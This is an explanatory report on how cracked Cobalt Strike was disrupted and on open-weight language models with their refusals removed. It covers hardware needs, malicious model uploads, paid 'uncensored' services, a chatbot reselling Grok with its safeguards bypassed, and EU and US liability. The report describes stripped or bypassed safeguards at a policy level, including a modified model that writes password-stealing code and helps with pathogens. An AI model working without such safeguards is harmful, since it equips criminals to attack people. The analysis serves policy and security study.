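In 2023 Microsoft took legal action with Fortra, which had bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about security threats. The case included copyright claims over the companies' software, and on 31 March a federal court in New York allowed the three organisations to disrupt the servers behind the attacks. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes the aim as removing cracked copies worldwide.

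Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike are unusually vulnerable to takedowns. Attackers use the program to control infected computers over the internet, so those computers have to contact a server. Investigators can scan the internet for these servers and ask the hosting companies to shut them down, without having to find and delete every copy of the program.

The police used the same approach on a larger scale between 24 and 28 June 2024, in an operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency and coordinated by Europol. The National Crime Agency reports that the partners acted against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them, or 86%, were offline.

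In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) adds that attackers' dwell time in the US had dropped to less than a week. The company largely credits automated systems that identify and verify the servers and notify the hosting companies. These systems matter because attackers can install the same cracked copy on a new server, which would have undone the effect of a single week of takedowns.

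Fortra has an interest in reporting success, and its figure covers copies of one program, not attacks. If every attacker who gave up Cobalt Strike switched to another tool, the number of attacks could have stayed the same. Attackers had alternatives, such as the free framework AdaptixC2, which turned up in real attacks in May 2025. But this doesn't show that its users had abandoned Cobalt Strike, let alone because of the crackdown. Finding out would take a count of break-ins by tool before and after 2023. Attackers who switch also have to learn the new program, and may make mistakes that expose them.

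### Hardware, quality and trust

A person who runs a modified language model privately has no need of a server that strangers can find, so the main obstacles are practical. The first is memory. The space that a model's weights occupy is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, needs 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 1,400 gigabytes at the same compression. Holding it would take at least 18 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, plus some extra memory for the model's working data. If each processor cost $2 an hour to rent, 18 would cost $36 an hour. Most hobbyists would not pay this for long, but a criminal group that expects a large ransom could easily afford it.

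People mostly modify models that are easy to run. In Garcia and colleagues' data, 41% of the uploads had between 3 and 8 billion weights. Small models also know less, so removing their refusals exposes less knowledge that could cause harm. The models that spread most easily have therefore tended to be the least dangerous. This protection weakens as small models improve.

Modified models may also be less useful than their compliance rates suggest. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which a modification raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Beginners may not notice that a confident answer is wrong, so poor quality limits what they can achieve more than it limits how many copies spread.

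People who download a copy from a stranger also risk running malicious code. OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository* describes a fake model that claimed to come from the genetics company 23andMe. Users downloaded it thousands of times before anyone noticed that it contained code for stealing cloud-computing passwords. Hugging Face deleted the model and now shows users malware scan results before they download one. Scans and warnings don't remove the risk, however. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws that let a malicious upload run code on any machine that loaded it.

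This danger probably deters careful organisations more than criminals, who can test a copy on a spare computer or rely on an uploader with a good reputation. The large copying accounts may therefore help the models spread both by compressing them and by giving users a familiar source.

### Paid services

Some companies run modified models for their customers, who then don't need the hardware or skill to install one themselves. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) describes an American company that removes refusals from open-weight models and sells access to the result. In October the company launched a cheaper version, which it marketed to security staff, among others. Wright (2026) notes that TechCrunch had already found that the company's AI would write code for stealing passwords and help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

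The company says its modifications leave the models' other abilities almost intact. It reports that one model scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test and completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours. Z.AI published the same two numbers for the unmodified original. Two exact matches would be surprising if the company had run both tests again, so it may have repeated Z.AI's results. Either way, the numbers are weak evidence about the modified version.

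Criminals sell similar services to one another. In *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, Markovic (2026) reports that the security company Sophos found one offered by subscription. But a service advertised as unrestricted may not use a modified model. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd describes a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals that was reselling access to Grok, an ordinary hosted model, with its safeguards bypassed. Grok's developer could cut off such a reseller by closing its accounts, but that would not stop a seller with its own copy of an open-weight model.

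Paid services spread dangerous capabilities to more people, but they are easier to disrupt than private copies. A seller has to accept payments, attract customers and keep servers online, all of which leave traces. An American company with a public website is even easier for the authorities to find, but they can act against it only if it has broken a law.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

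The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. These include documenting the model and having a policy on copyright. The Act exempts many open-source developers from some of the paperwork. But if a model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk, its provider must assess and reduce that risk even if it publishes the weights.

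In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the changes.

People who remove refusals come nowhere near this threshold. Even the far heavier fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. For the same model, the amount of computing is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning took

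300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

of the original computing. The researchers would have had to train on about 600 times as many tokens to reach a third. The threshold spares thousands of businesses that make small, harmless changes to a model, but computing is a poor measure of danger when a few examples can remove a safeguard.

Other rules still apply to modified models. A company that builds a modified model into an app is the provider of that app, and its duties depend on what the app does. The EU's ban on nudification tools applies however little computing the modification took. People who use a modified model to break into a computer are liable under ordinary criminal law. The main gap is the case where an uploader publishes a modified model for general use and a stranger later misuses it.

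Copyright, which Microsoft and Fortra used in court, is unlikely to fill this gap. Fortra never gave criminals permission to copy Cobalt Strike, whereas developers of open-weight models usually allow people to modify and share them. Some licences set limits, but users often ignore them. Lin and colleagues identified 98 open models behind commercial "uncensored" websites, and the licences of 25 did not permit that use.

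American law requires even less of modifiers. No federal policy makes AI developers include specific safeguards, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026), and the government's voluntary scheme for checking new models before release does not cover open-source ones. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that an American company could therefore sell dangerous capabilities without oversight.
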